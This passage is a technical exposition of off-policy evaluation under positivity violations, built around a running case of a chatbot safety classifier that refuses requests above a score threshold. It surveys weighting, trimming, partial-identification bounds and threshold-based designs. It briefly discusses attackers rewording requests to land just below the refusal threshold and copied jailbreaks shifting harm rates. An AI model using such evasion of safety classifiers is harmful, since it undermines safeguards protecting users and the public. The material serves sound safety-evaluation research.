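*Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) deals with subgroups that rarely or never receive a treatment. *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Porter, 2011) distinguishes structural violations of positivity, which follow from a rule, from practical violations, which arise by chance. The refusals in the running case are structural violations because they follow from the policy's rule.

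Practical violations of positivity would occur if the system sometimes answered requests it normally refuses. Suppose it answers a certain kind of borderline request with probability 0.001, and the log contains 1,000 such requests. There is a 37% chance that it answered none of them. If it answered exactly one, that answer has a weight of 1,000, so the estimated number of harmful answers in the group is 1,000 if the answer was harmful and 0 if it wasn't.

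Analysts often look for extreme weights, but these reveal a practical violation only if the log contains at least one of the rare answers. Porter explains that when the number of treated people in a subgroup drops from a few to none, the variance of the estimate can fall while its bias rises quickly. The extreme weights disappear because the subgroup has no treated people left to weight.

The running case would pass the usual checks on weights, even though a list of the propensities would immediately show that 10,000 of them are zero. With the classifier off, the largest weight is 1. Jeunen and colleagues also describe the effective sample size, which estimates how many observations collected under the target policy would be as informative as the weighted log. The standard formula gives 990,000, which looks excellent.

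For less obvious cases, Petersen and colleagues propose a diagnostic called the parametric bootstrap. The analyst fits one model of who gets treated and another of the outcomes, then uses them to generate many artificial datasets. The true effect in these datasets is known, so the analyst can run the chosen estimator on each one and see how far the average estimate is from the true effect.

Porter tested the diagnostic on simulated data in which the probability of treatment ranged from 0.001 to 1 and the true effect was 1. Over 250 samples of 1,000 people, inverse weighting overestimated the effect by 0.54 on average. The bootstrap estimate of this bias, based on ten of those samples, was 0.42, or 78% of the actual bias. In a harder simulation, with samples of 200 and a covariate that nearly determined the treatment, the bootstrap estimate was only 35% of the actual bias.

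Porter also applied the bootstrap to an estimate of how a viral mutation affected HIV patients' response to the drug lopinavir. The data covered 401 changes of treatment, and the mutation was present in 1% of them. One method gave a large effect, 2.85, with a standard error of 0.14. The bootstrap estimate of the bias was −0.37, more than twice the standard error. Porter therefore calculated the standard error a second time and got 2.77, which meant that the data contained essentially no information about the mutation's effect.

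This diagnostic would be much weaker on a log with deterministic refusals, because the artificial logs would contain the same gap and the "true" harm in the gap would come from the fitted outcome model. The bootstrap estimate of bias would be −0.2 percentage points if that model predicted harmful answers to 20% of the refused requests, and zero if it predicted none, but neither result would be evidence about H.

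### Clipping, trimming and overlap weights

When an estimate depends on a few huge weights, statisticians have several standard methods that can make it more stable, but all of them change what the estimate measures.

Clipping, also called truncation, puts a ceiling M on the weights. For a request that the target policy always answers, the clipped estimator has an expected value of min(1, M · π₀) times the probability of harm. With a ceiling of 40 and a propensity π₀ of 0.01, this is 0.4 times the probability of harm, so the estimator evaluates a policy that answers such requests only 40% of the time. With a propensity of zero, the clipped and unclipped estimators both evaluate a policy that never answers them.

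Even when positivity holds, clipping can make an estimate less accurate. In Porter's first simulation above, clipping the estimated propensities to between 0.025 and 0.975 reduced the variance of inverse weighting from 0.69 to 0.09 but doubled the bias from 0.54 to 1.08. The mean squared error, which combines the two, rose from 0.99 to 1.26.

Trimming removes people with extreme propensities from the analysis. Crump and colleagues introduced a widely used version in 2009. They choose the cut-off that minimizes the variance of the estimated average effect in the remaining sample, as *Propensity Score Matching and Subclassification in Observational Studies with Multi-level Treatments* (2015) explains. According to *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025), a popular rule of thumb keeps only propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. In the running case every propensity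 is 0 or 1, so the rule would discard all 1,000,000 requests. Discarding only the requests with low propensities would leave the 990,000 answered requests, whose known harm rate is 0.05%.

Overlap weights avoid a sharp cut-off. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), a review of four decades of work on estimating effects without experiments, describes them as proportional to the propensity times one minus the propensity, so people who were about equally likely to be treated or untreated get the most weight. A request with a propensity of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, but every request in the running case gets a weight of zero because its propensity is either 0 or 1. If the system had tossed a coin for requests scoring between 0.78 and 0.82, all the weight would fall on that band and the estimate would describe only those requests.

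These methods have worked well where the narrower question is still worth asking. The same review concludes that when overlap is poor, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator. Trimming keeps the patients for whom either treatment is a realistic option, and a doctor may care most about those patients. But *Nonparametric tests for treatment effect heterogeneity in observational studies* (2021) cautions that trimming changes the reference population. Crump and colleagues acknowledged this by beginning the title of a 2006 paper with "Moving the goalposts" (listed in *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity*, 2023). Trimming cannot help estimate what a classifier's refusals prevented, because it removes all the refused requests.

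Another response is to adjust for fewer covariates, which can hide the violation. If an analyst of the running case leaves out the risk score and everything related to it, the estimated propensity is 0.99 for every request. Positivity appears to hold, and the weighted harm rate is 0.0505%, the same as before. But the system refused requests based on the score, which is presumably related to danger, so leaving it out brings back confounding. Petersen and colleagues describe restricting the sample, restricting the covariates and changing the intervention as ways of moving away from the original question to one that the data can answer.

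### Choosing policies that the log supports

Sachdeva and colleagues prove that inverse weighting can fail badly at training a good decision policy from a log with missing support, even with unlimited data. In their example, rewards range from −1 to 0, and a good policy has an expected reward of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Training may select the bad policy if its support divergence is 0.6 or more, because the estimator gives unsupported actions a reward of 0, the highest possible.

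"Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support" proposes three remedies. Action restriction forbids any action that the logging policy never took. Reward extrapolation fills in the missing rewards with either the lowest possible value or a model's predictions. Policy restriction limits the choice to policies whose support divergence is at most a chosen limit, κ.

They tested these on two datasets. One was CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes, where the action was to choose a class and the reward was 1 for a correct choice. The other came from credit-card fraud detection, but they discarded the fraud labels and used eight of the 28 features as the rewards for eight artificial actions, so the results provide little evidence about catching fraud. In both datasets, they created gaps by setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero.

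Plain inverse weighting did worse as more actions lost support. Action restriction also did poorly, and the researchers suspect this is because it often removed the best action. Policy restriction and a doubly robust method, which combines weighting with model predictions, did well on both datasets. When the researchers weakened the prediction model by training it on fewer input features, the methods that relied on it became much less accurate. Policy restriction was unaffected because it doesn't use such a model.

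On the images, policy restriction reached a test accuracy of 88.4% with 43% of actions unsupported, and 84.7% with 81% unsupported. (These figures are labeled as error rates in the paper's caption, but they match the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper.) The researchers chose how strict to make the restriction by estimating the missing rewards from the rarest actions in the log. With full knowledge of the outcomes, they could have reached 85.2% in the case with 81% unsupported. Assuming the lowest reward for unsupported actions gave 83.5%.

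Policy restriction could help a provider that wants to loosen its classifier cautiously. A limit of 0.1% on unsupported answers would allow a threshold of up to 0.82. The current harm rate is 0.05%, so even this change could triple it. A sensible value of κ therefore depends on how rare harmful answers already are.

The remedy is less useful to an evaluator who wants to know what the existing refusals prevented, because Sachdeva and colleagues could succeed by finding a good policy that mostly avoided the gaps. Action restriction would limit the evaluator to policies that never answer the refused requests. Estimating missing rewards from rare actions would not work either. Under a fixed threshold, each request has only one supported action, so the method would use the average harm rate of the logged decisions, which is again 0.0505%.

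Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, notes that hard eligibility rules and safety constraints commonly cause these gaps, and proposes a newer method that uses a user's history to address them. It replaces the propensity given the current request with the propensity given an earlier context, such as the user's previous request. For example, the system might answer 95% of the next requests from people who last asked about cleaning products. When evaluating a policy that answers everything, those answers would then have a weight of 1 / 0.95, which is well defined. Tamano reports that the method performed substantially better than standard methods in experiments, particularly as the proportion of people affected by support violations grew.

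The method combines these weights with a model that predicts outcomes. To be unbiased, it also requires that the model's error not vary with the current request once the earlier context and the action are fixed. For refusals, the model would have to be wrong by the same amount on answered and refused requests from users with the same history. That seems doubtful when a classifier has separated the requests by how dangerous they look, and the log can't be used to test it because it contains no answers to the refused requests.

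## Bounding the answer without new data

An evaluator can use a log of deterministic refusals to narrow the harm the refusals prevented to a range, but not to a single figure. Statisticians call this partial identification. The more the evaluator assumes about the refused requests, the narrower the range.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, start by splitting the value of the target policy into a supported part and an unsupported part:

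V(π) = E[ π(answer | X) · Y(answer) · 1{π₀(answer | X) > 0} ] + E[ π(answer | X) · Y(answer) · 1{π₀(answer | X) = 0} ]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 when it doesn't. The supported part covers requests that the logging policy might have answered, so inverse propensity weighting can estimate it. In the running case with the classifier off, the supported part is 500 / 1,000,000 and the unsupported part is H / 1,000,000. The methods below all put limits on the unsupported part.

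### Worst-case bounds

The best-known limits come from *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990). *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, explains the reasoning. The average outcome if everyone received a treatment combines the observed average for people who received it with the unobserved average that everyone else would have had under it. Manski replaced the unobserved average with the lowest value the outcome can take to get the lower limit, and with the highest to get the upper limit.

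Let h be the harm share of the refused requests, so that H = 10,000h. The harm rate with the classifier off is then

0.99 × (500 / 990,000) + 0.01 × h = 0.0005 + 0.01h

Since h lies between 0 and 1, the harm rate lies between 0.05% and 1.05%, precision between 0 and 1, and recall between 0 and 0.952. The two limits on the harm rate are the values that inverse weighting gave earlier under opposite codings of harm. An evaluator who reports both no longer hides an assumption in the coding.

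The range for the harm rate is one percentage point wide because 1% of all requests are ones that the target policy would answer but the logging policy always refused. With a threshold of 0.82, the target policy would answer only 1,000 such requests, so its harm rate would lie between 0.05% and 0.15%. At 0.90, the range is 0.05% to 0.55%.

When comparing two policies, we should bound the difference between them directly. If both would answer a request, its outcome cancels, whatever it is. Only the requests on which they disagree matter:

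V(π′) − V(π) = E[ (π′(answer | X) − π(answer | X)) · Y(answer) ]

Raising the threshold from 0.82 to 0.90 increases the harm rate by between 0 and 0.40 percentage points. The change can't be negative, because at 0.90 the system answers every request it answers at 0.82, plus 4,000 more. Subtracting the separate ranges for the two thresholds ignores this overlap and gives a wider range of −0.10 to +0.50 points.

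Even so, worst-case bounds are often too wide to support a decision. The new classifier described earlier refuses 3,000 requests that the old one answered and answers 3,000 that the old one refused. It could prevent at most the 500 harmful answers in the log, and it could add as many as 3,000 new ones. Whatever the logged outcomes had been, these bounds could not have shown that the new classifier is safer.

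### Assuming that harm rises with the score

Khan and colleagues also consider monotonicity, the assumption that the average outcome never falls as some feature rises. They give the example of a medical risk score. The assumption also seems natural for a classifier's score, since developers train classifiers to give higher scores to more dangerous requests.

In the running case, the harm share is 20% just below the threshold. If it never falls as the score rises, it is at least 20% at every score above 0.8. H is then at least 2,000, precision is at least 0.20, and recall is at least 2,000 / 2,500, or 0.80. The upper limits don't change, because the harm share could still jump to 100% just above the threshold.

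The bound depends heavily on this assumption, which could be false because the model has its own refusal training. The model might always refuse a request that names a nerve agent and asks for a synthesis route, which might score 0.99, but answer a disguised version that scores 0.82. If the top of the scale consists mostly of blatant requests, the harm share could fall there, and H could be well below 2,000. Monotonicity is easier to defend when comparing with a model that has no refusal training.

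An evaluator can check whether the harm share rises with the score among answered requests. A fall would be a good reason to drop the assumption. A steady rise would support it only weakly, because the model may respond differently to the kinds of request the classifier blocks.

### Limiting how fast harm can rise

To lower the upper limit, we need to assume something about how quickly the harm share can change. Write m(s) for the harm share at score s. A Lipschitz condition with constant L requires, for any two scores s and s′, that

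|m(s) − m(s′)| ≤ L · |s − s′|

With L = 2, for example, a rise of 0.1 in the score can change the harm share by at most 20 percentage points. Starting from 0.20 at the threshold, the harm share at a higher score s can be no more than 0.20 + L(s − 0.8), and no more than 1. The refused scores are spread evenly over an interval of length 0.2, so the highest possible average is

h_max = (1 / 0.2) ∫ from 0.8 to 1 of min(1, 0.20 + L(s − 0.8)) ds

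For L = 2 the line reaches only 0.60 at the top of the scale, so the cap of 1 never applies:

h_max = 5 × (0.20 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2² / 2) = 5 × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.40

For L = 5 the line reaches 1 at a score of 0.96 and stays there for the remaining 0.04:

h_max = 5 × (0.20 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.16² / 2 + 0.04) = 5 × (0.032 + 0.064 + 0.04) = 0.68

The same condition gives a lower limit, because the harm share can't fall faster than L either. That limit is weaker than the one from monotonicity.

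| Assumption | Harm share of refused requests | Recall | Harm rate, classifier off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.952 | 0.05% to 1.05% |
| L = 5 only | 0.02 to 0.68 | 0.286 to 0.932 | 0.07% to 0.73% |
| L = 2 only | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.50 to 0.889 | 0.10% to 0.45% |
| Never falls | 0.20 to 1 | 0.80 to 0.952 | 0.25% to 1.05% |
| Never falls, L = 5 | 0.20 to 0.68 | 0.80 to 0.932 | 0.25% to 0.73% |
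| Never falls, L = 2 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.80 to 0.889 | 0.25% to 0.45% |

Suppose the provider later replays the refused requests with the classifier off and finds a harm share of 0.60. This is inside the range for L = 5 but well outside the range for L = 2. An evaluator who had reported the L = 2 range would have been wrong by at least 2,000 harmful answers.

It would have been hard to foresee this from the log. Suppose that the harm share climbs steadily from 10% at a score of 0.70 to 20% at 0.80, a slope of 1, which fits the 300 harmful answers among the 2,000 requests in that band. L = 2 would have looked cautious because it allows for twice that slope. But an average of 0.60 requires L to be at least 4. With L = 4, the highest possible harm share rises in a straight line from 0.20 at the threshold to 1 at the top, which averages 0.60, and any smaller L gives a lower average.

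Khan and colleagues make the same point in general terms. The steepest slope among supported cases gives a minimum for L, but the outcome may vary more sharply where there is no data. Choosing a higher value requires subjective judgement about the problem.

They therefore advise against committing to one value of L. An evaluator can instead state what a policy must achieve and work out which values of L would guarantee it. Suppose the provider will raise its threshold to 0.90 only if the harm rate stays at or below 0.25%. The 5,000 released requests may then add at most 2,000 harmful answers, or an average harm share of 0.40. The highest average the condition allows between 0.80 and 0.90 is 0.20 + 0.05L, so the requirement holds if L is at most 4. Safety reviewers can debate whether it is plausible that L is at most 4, which is more useful than debating an interval based on a value of L that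 somebody picked in advance.

The bounds for small threshold changes depend much less on L. If the harm share never falls, a threshold of 0.82 would add between 200 and 220 harmful answers with L = 2, and between 200 and 250 with L = 5. The released requests are all close to ones that the system answered, so their harm share cannot differ much.

### Using more than the score

Requests have many features besides a risk score, and Khan and colleagues' method allows for any number of them. The evaluator chooses a distance d between requests and fits a model μ̂ that predicts the probability of harm among the answered ones. A computer then looks for the lowest total harm that the refused requests could have caused without breaking the Lipschitz condition. For n logged requests, with tᵢ as the assumed probability of harm for request i, this is a linear program:

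minimize (1/n) Σ tᵢ · π(answer | Xᵢ), summed over the refused requests

subject to |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L · d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of requests, and tᵢ = μ̂(Xᵢ) for every answered request

Maximizing the same sum gives the upper limit. A general-purpose solver could need a number of steps proportional to n⁵, which is out of the question for a million requests. Khan and colleagues prove that a simple formula gives the solution. With harm limited to between 0 and 1, the lower limit for refused request i is

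tᵢ = max( 0, max over answered j of [ μ̂(Xⱼ) − L · d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) ] )

and the upper limit is the smallest value of μ̂(Xⱼ) + L · d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), or 1 if that is lower.

Suppose L is 2 and a refused request lies between two answered ones. One is 0.1 away with a predicted harm probability of 0.3, and the other is 0.3 away with a predicted harm probability of 0.8. The nearer request limits the refused request's harm probability to between 0.1 and 0.5. The farther one implies that it is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and gives no useful upper limit. Together they give a range of 0.2 to 0.5, so the nearest answered request doesn't always supply both limits.

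The formula can leave out constraints between refused requests because of the triangle inequality. A limit derived by going from an answered request through one refused request to another covers at least as much distance as the direct route, so it can't be tighter. This shortcut can fail if we also assume monotonicity and use more than one feature. Khan and colleagues construct a case in which monotonicity raises the lower limit for one refused point, which then raises the lower limit for another refused point nearby.

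The formula takes about n² operations. In the running case, that means comparing each of 10,000 refused requests with each of 990,000 answered ones, which requires computing 9.9 billion distances. Using only the nearest answered request takes less computation and gives a wider but still valid range.

### Two tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested the method on two datasets in which they could calculate the true value. One was a standard yeast classification dataset, from which they kept 1,299 observations in four classes. The action was to guess the class, and the reward was 1 for a correct guess. The target policy guessed at random using the probabilities from a fitted model. The logging policy used the same probabilities but set any below 0.05 to zero, which created the missing support.

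They drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes and counted how often the interval contained the true value, with a tolerance of 0.01.

| Assumption | 1,000 observations | 5,000 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| L = 2 | 59.7% | 85.9% | 9.5% |
| L = 3 | 64.6% | 89.7% | 96.9% |
| L = 5 | 70.6% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| Worst-case bounds | 75.0% | 95.6% | 99.2% |

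The collapse at L = 1 and L = 2 happened because the fitted model changed faster than L allowed. The linear program then had no solution, and the researchers counted that as a miss. With L = 2 and 10,000 observations, only 10.6% of samples had a solution. An evaluator can therefore use a log to detect a value of L that is too small for the supported cases.

The good results at L = 5 are less impressive than they look. All eight features ran from 0 to 1, and at L = 5 two observations place no limit on each other if they differ by 0.2 or more in any one feature. The intervals also make no allowance for sampling error, so with 1,000 observations even the worst-case bounds missed the true value a quarter of the time, although their assumption was true by construction.

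The other dataset is closer to a safety threshold. In May 2009, Yahoo picked articles at random from a pool to show visitors to its front page, and recorded whether they clicked. Khan and colleagues took one hour of this data, with 16,628 visits. They imagined a cautious site that picked from the full pool only for users scoring above 0.5 on a certain feature, and showed everyone else only articles expected to do well. They discarded the visits that didn't fit this rule and used the remaining 10,086 to estimate the click rate if the site lowered the cut-off and picked from the full pool for more people.

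| New cut-off | Visits without support | Reduction in interval width from assuming L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

The reductions are relative to the worst-case bounds. Smoothness helped most when the new cut-off was close to the old one, as it does with the threshold of 0.82 in the running case. Using the fitted model's predictions alone overestimated the click rate, and by more as the cut-off moved further away. For larger values of L, the intervals consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the randomized data.

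Clicks on news articles are a fairly easy test, though. Each user had only five numerical features, and there was no reason to expect a sudden change in behaviour at the cut-off. By contrast, developers set a safety classifier's threshold where they expect the danger to increase.

### Which requests are close to each other

Smoothness depends on how distance is measured. Khan and colleagues tested only numerical features, so extending the idea to text is an inference, and there are good reasons to doubt that it works well.

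"Which cleaners must I not mix in a closed room?" and "Which cleaners must I mix in a closed room?" differ by one word. A distance that counts changed words would treat them as close, as would many measures of topic, but someone sending the first wants a safety warning and someone sending the second may want a poison. If the distance between them is 0.05 and the probabilities of a harmful answer are 0.02 and 0.72, L must be at least 0.70 / 0.05 = 14. At that value, the method returns the worst-case bounds for any refused request more than about 0.07 from every answered one.

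Adding features doesn't necessarily help. Khan and colleagues warn that most points are far apart in a space with very many dimensions, so the bounds are loose. The bounds also become harder to estimate precisely. The mean squared error of their estimates shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is now the number of dimensions. They prove that no method can do much better. Halving the typical error takes about 8 times as much data with one feature and about 1,000 times as much with eight. Language models' numerical representations of text often have hundreds of dimensions or more.

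Distances based on the model's activations during generation, which Li and Zhan's guard uses, might follow harm more closely. But collecting these activations for a refused request means regenerating the answer, so the evaluator would no longer need bounds.

The classifier's score may be the most practical choice. The Lipschitz condition then applies to the average harm share at each score, so two similar texts can differ greatly in harm as long as the mix of requests changes gradually with the score. The condition can still fail if, for example, thousands of users copy a jailbreak that scores 0.95, because the harm share could jump at that point.

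The value of L also depends on the scale of the score. Many classifiers compute log-odds and convert them to a number between 0 and 1. On the converted scale, the step from 0.90 to 0.99 is slightly smaller than the step from 0.80 to 0.90, but it is about three times as large in log-odds. A Lipschitz condition on the log-odds would therefore allow the harm share to change much more near the top of the converted scale.

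### Choosing a policy by its worst case

Bounds can also help a provider choose a new threshold. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for this in pre-trial risk assessment, where courts use fixed scoring rules to advise judges on whether to release people awaiting trial. The rules are deterministic to keep them transparent, so standard methods for learning a better rule from past data don't apply.

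Their method uses the observed outcomes where a proposed rule agrees with the old one. Where the rules disagree, it assumes the worst outcome consistent with a condition such as a Lipschitz limit. It then selects the rule whose worst case is best.

If the candidates include the old rule, this procedure never chooses a worse one. The data already cover every decision the old rule makes, so its worst case equals its actual value, and another rule can be chosen only if its worst case is at least as good. With limited data, this guarantee holds only with some probability, and the policy-maker can set how much risk of a worse outcome to accept.

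In the running case, suppose that a harmless answer is worth 1, a harmful answer −3, and a refusal 0. Releasing a request is worthwhile if its probability of harm is below 1/4. Without a smoothness assumption, the worst case is that every refused request would get a harmful answer, so the provider should keep the threshold at 0.80. With L = 2, the highest possible harm share reaches 0.25 at a score of 0.825, so the threshold can rise to that point. With L = 5, it can rise only to 0.81.

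If a harmful answer does nine times as much harm as a harmless answer does good, requests are worth answering only when the probability of harm is below 10%. The share of harmful answers in the log is higher than that for scores between 0.70 and 0.80, so the provider should lower the threshold to 0.70. That decision needs no assumption about refused requests. For most serious harms the ratio would be far higher, which makes this method less likely to ever justify a looser threshold.

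The safeguard also fails if L is too small. Raising the threshold to 0.825 releases 1,250 requests, and L = 2 implies that at most about 281 of them would get harmful answers. If the true harm share is 0.60 throughout the refused group, the actual number is 750.

In a February 2022 draft of *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, the method raised the threshold from 4 points to 6 for a flag that warns judges about violent crime. This resembles loosening a refusal threshold, because people with 4 or 5 points, all of whom the old rule flagged, would no longer get the flag. But judges still make the final decision about release, whereas no human reviews an allowed request before it is answered.

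Because the method is cautious, it may pass over a better rule. According to the supplemental appendix to *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, the loss relative to the best available rule depends on how uncertain the outcomes are in cases where that rule differs from the old one. Caution therefore loses little for a provider whose current threshold is nearly right, but could lose a great deal for one that refuses far too much.

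A method that is good at choosing rules may be poor at estimating their value. Khan and colleagues point out that subtracting 100 from every rule's lower bound would leave the choice unchanged but make the bound useless as an estimate. Ben-Michael and colleagues build their bounds from a confidence band around the outcome model, which adds a margin of safety. On the yeast data, the resulting intervals were 43% to 58% wider than those of Khan and colleagues.

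### Adding sampling error to the bounds

The bounds in the running case treat the shares in the log as exact. In practice both ends of the range are estimates. According to *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026), the standard way to allow for this is an interval that Imbens and Manski proposed in 2004. *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) gives the formula, which extends each end by a multiple Z of its standard error:

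[ lower bound − Z · SE(lower), upper bound + Z · SE(upper) ]

For 95% confidence, Z is 1.96 if the bounds coincide, as in an ordinary confidence interval, and falls to about 1.645 if they are far apart. The smaller number is enough because the interval only has to cover the true value, not the whole range between the bounds. If the true value is at the lower end of a wide range, sampling error could push the lower limit above it, but is very unlikely to push the upper limit below it, so the whole 5% chance of a miss can go to one side.

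The worst-case lower and upper bounds on the harm rate with the classifier off have standard errors of about 0.002 and 0.010 percentage points. Allowing for this sampling error widens the interval only slightly, from 0.05%–1.05% to 0.046%–1.067%, so most of its width still comes from uncertainty about the refused requests.

Sampling error matters more once the bounds depend on the harm share near the threshold. If the answered requests between 0.70 and 0.80 are spread evenly, only 200 of them score above 0.79, and about 39 of those got harmful answers. The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the harm share in that band is 15%. Under monotonicity, using that limit reduces the lower bound on H from 2,000 to about 1,500, and the lower bound on recall from 0.80 to 0.75.

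It is less clear how to calculate an interval for smoothness bounds with several features. Khan and colleagues say that the estimates converge too slowly for the standard methods to apply, and leave the problem to future work. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), a study of how conferences match papers with reviewers, used Imbens and Manski's intervals for Lipschitz and monotonicity bounds anyway. The researchers acknowledged that a key condition was difficult to verify. They compared their intervals with those from a version that assumes the fraction of missing data is known in advance, and the results were nearly identical. This is reassuring about the sampling error, but both versions take the Lipschitz constant as given.

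## Using thresholds, version changes and chance variation in refusals

An evaluator can often learn more than the bounds provide if the log contains answered requests that closely resemble refused ones. Even a system that looks fully deterministic produces some. Two nearly identical requests can score on opposite sides of the classifier's refusal threshold, and a provider may replace its classifier with one that refuses different requests. When the model itself generates the refusal, it may also answer the same request on the next try.

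### Comparing requests on either side of the threshold

In the running case, a request that scores 0.799 gets an answer and one that scores 0.801 gets a refusal. A trivial rewording could move a score by that much, so the two requests are probably about equally dangerous. Regression discontinuity, a method common in the social sciences, relies on such comparisons. It measures how much the average outcome jumps at a cut-off and attributes the jump to the decision, on the assumption that nothing else changes abruptly there.

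The average outcome for harmful answers is 0.20 just below the threshold and 0 just above it, because a refusal delivers no answer. The 20-percentage-point difference means about one in five of the requests the classifier only just refused would have received a harmful answer. But this figure is just the harm share below the threshold, so the comparison adds no new information, and it is no guide to requests that scored 0.95.

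The method is more useful when the outcome under a refusal is also unknown, as with users' later behaviour. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used it to study Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold. It deletes comments that score above a higher threshold and warns the people who wrote them. The data covered 412 million comments that American adults posted between June and August 2022. A randomized experiment would have meant leaving some harmful comments up on purpose, and malicious users might have exploited it.

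Facebook's thresholds change only the odds of an intervention. Users report some comments that score below a threshold, and other systems protect some that score above it. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides one jump by another:

effect at the threshold = (jump in the average outcome) / (jump in the probability of deletion)

Suppose a chatbot's chance of refusing a request jumps from 5% to 85% at the threshold, and the average number of policy violations a user commits over the following week drops from 0.34 to 0.30. The effect of a refusal is then −0.04 / 0.80 = −0.05 violations. This estimate applies only to requests near the threshold that would be refused on one side of it and answered on the other.

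Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors found that, among users with no recent violations, deleting a comment reduced the number of the user's later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. The reduction was 0.12 comments over seven days, against an average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. Deletion also led these users to post 4.6 fewer comments, against an average of 13. After 28 days the effect on rule-breaking remained, but the effect on commenting was no longer statistically significant. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced rule-breaking among other participants. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anything they measured.

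A provider could use the same design to estimate how many users cancel their subscriptions after a refusal, for requests near the threshold. The result might not hold for requests far from it, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study. They also note that they could compare deletion only with hiding, so they may have underestimated the effect of deletion.

Chatbots face a further problem because attackers who reword a dangerous request until it gets through will tend to stop just below the threshold. The requests there would then include an unusual number of successful attacks, and their harm share could be a poor estimate of the harm share just above the threshold. An evaluator can check for this by plotting the scores, since a pile-up just below 0.80 would be a warning sign.

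### The approximate propensity score

Regression discontinuity normally deals with one score and two actions. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extended the idea to policies with many inputs and several actions. They replace the ordinary propensity with an approximate propensity score, which is the average probability of an action in a small neighbourhood around a case, as the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing:

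p(a | x) = lim_{δ→0} [ average of π₀(a | x*) over all x* within distance δ of x ]

For requests described only by their score, the approximate propensity of an answer is 1 below 0.8, 0 above it and 0.5 exactly at the threshold. With real data, the evaluator has to pick a small fixed δ. If δ is 0.01, the neighbourhood of a request scoring 0.795 runs from 0.785 to 0.805. The system answers requests in three quarters of that range, so the approximate propensity is 0.75. At 0.805 it is 0.25, and at 0.83 it is 0.

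When a policy is too complicated for a formula, the evaluator can pick random points near the case, run the policy on each, and count how often it takes the action. This is easy with numerical features, but there is no obvious way to pick random points near a text. For refusals, the classifier's score is probably the most practical measure of nearness.

The estimator has three steps:

1. Keep only the cases whose approximate propensity is strictly between 0 and 1.
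2. Regress the outcome on the action taken and the approximate propensity. The coefficient on the action, β, estimates the difference in average outcome between answering and refusing.
3. Apply β to every request on which the target policy and the logging policy differ: V̂(π) = V̂(π₀) + β · E[ π(answer | X) − π₀(answer | X) ].

Narita and his co-authors prove that the estimate converges to the true value for any target policy, including one that answers everything, if the average difference in outcome between two actions is the same in every context. The proof avoids the positivity problem only because of this assumption. Without it, the data identify the difference only at the boundary.

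Their two simulations each used 50,000 artificial people, 100 features and five actions. In one, the logging policy chose at random for about 1% of people and deterministically for the rest. The new estimator's typical error was between 0.112 and 0.115, depending on δ, slightly lower than the 0.118 for an estimator that used only the randomized people. In the other, the logging policy was entirely deterministic, and the new estimator's typical error was below 0.06, compared with 0.342 for a linear prediction model.

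The second result is limited because both simulations held the difference between actions constant, so neither tested what happens when it varies. The linear model also assumed a constant difference, and did badly because it got the effect of the other features wrong.

The researchers also applied the method to a coupon campaign at Mercari, an online marketplace. The company predicted how much a coupon would increase each new customer's purchases and recommended one for the 80% with the largest predicted effects. Customers with a recommendation spent slightly less than those without, which suggests that the policy picked people who were unlikely to buy anything. But near the cut-off, the estimated effect of a recommendation was positive, between 35% and 92% of average spending.

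Mercari takes 10% of each sale, so extra coupons pay off if each dollar they cost brings in more than ten dollars of purchases. The estimates of purchases per dollar ranged from 80 to 134 dollars, with large standard errors (130 for the narrowest neighbourhood and 28 for the widest). Narita and colleagues conclude that a slightly lower cut-off would be profitable even if the effect isn't constant. Larger changes seem to call for caution, because a company that targets coupons by predicted effect must believe the effect differs between customers.

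### Moving away from the threshold

In the running case, β is 0.20. Turning the classifier off changes the decision for 1% of requests, so the estimated harm rate is

0.05% + 0.20 × 1% = 0.25%

If the harm share of the refused requests is really 0.60, as in the replay imagined earlier, the true rate is 0.65%. The estimator misses 4,000 of the 6,000 harmful answers.

This error follows from the assumption of a constant difference. For coupons, rich customers can spend more than poor ones under that assumption, as long as the coupon adds the same amount for both. But refusals always produce zero harm, so a constant difference between answering and refusing means a constant harm share. A request scoring 0.99 would then be no more dangerous than one scoring 0.01, and the classifier would be useless. A harm share of 20% everywhere would also mean 198,000 harmful answers among the 990,000 answered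 requests, but the log contains 500.

Narita and his co-authors suggest a weaker version, in which the evaluator divides the cases into cells and assumes a constant difference only within each cell. Every cell must touch the boundary. We could use topics as cells and let requests about chemistry be more dangerous than requests about locks. But a cell of requests scoring from 0.95 to 1 wouldn't touch the boundary, so the method can't handle the variation that matters most.

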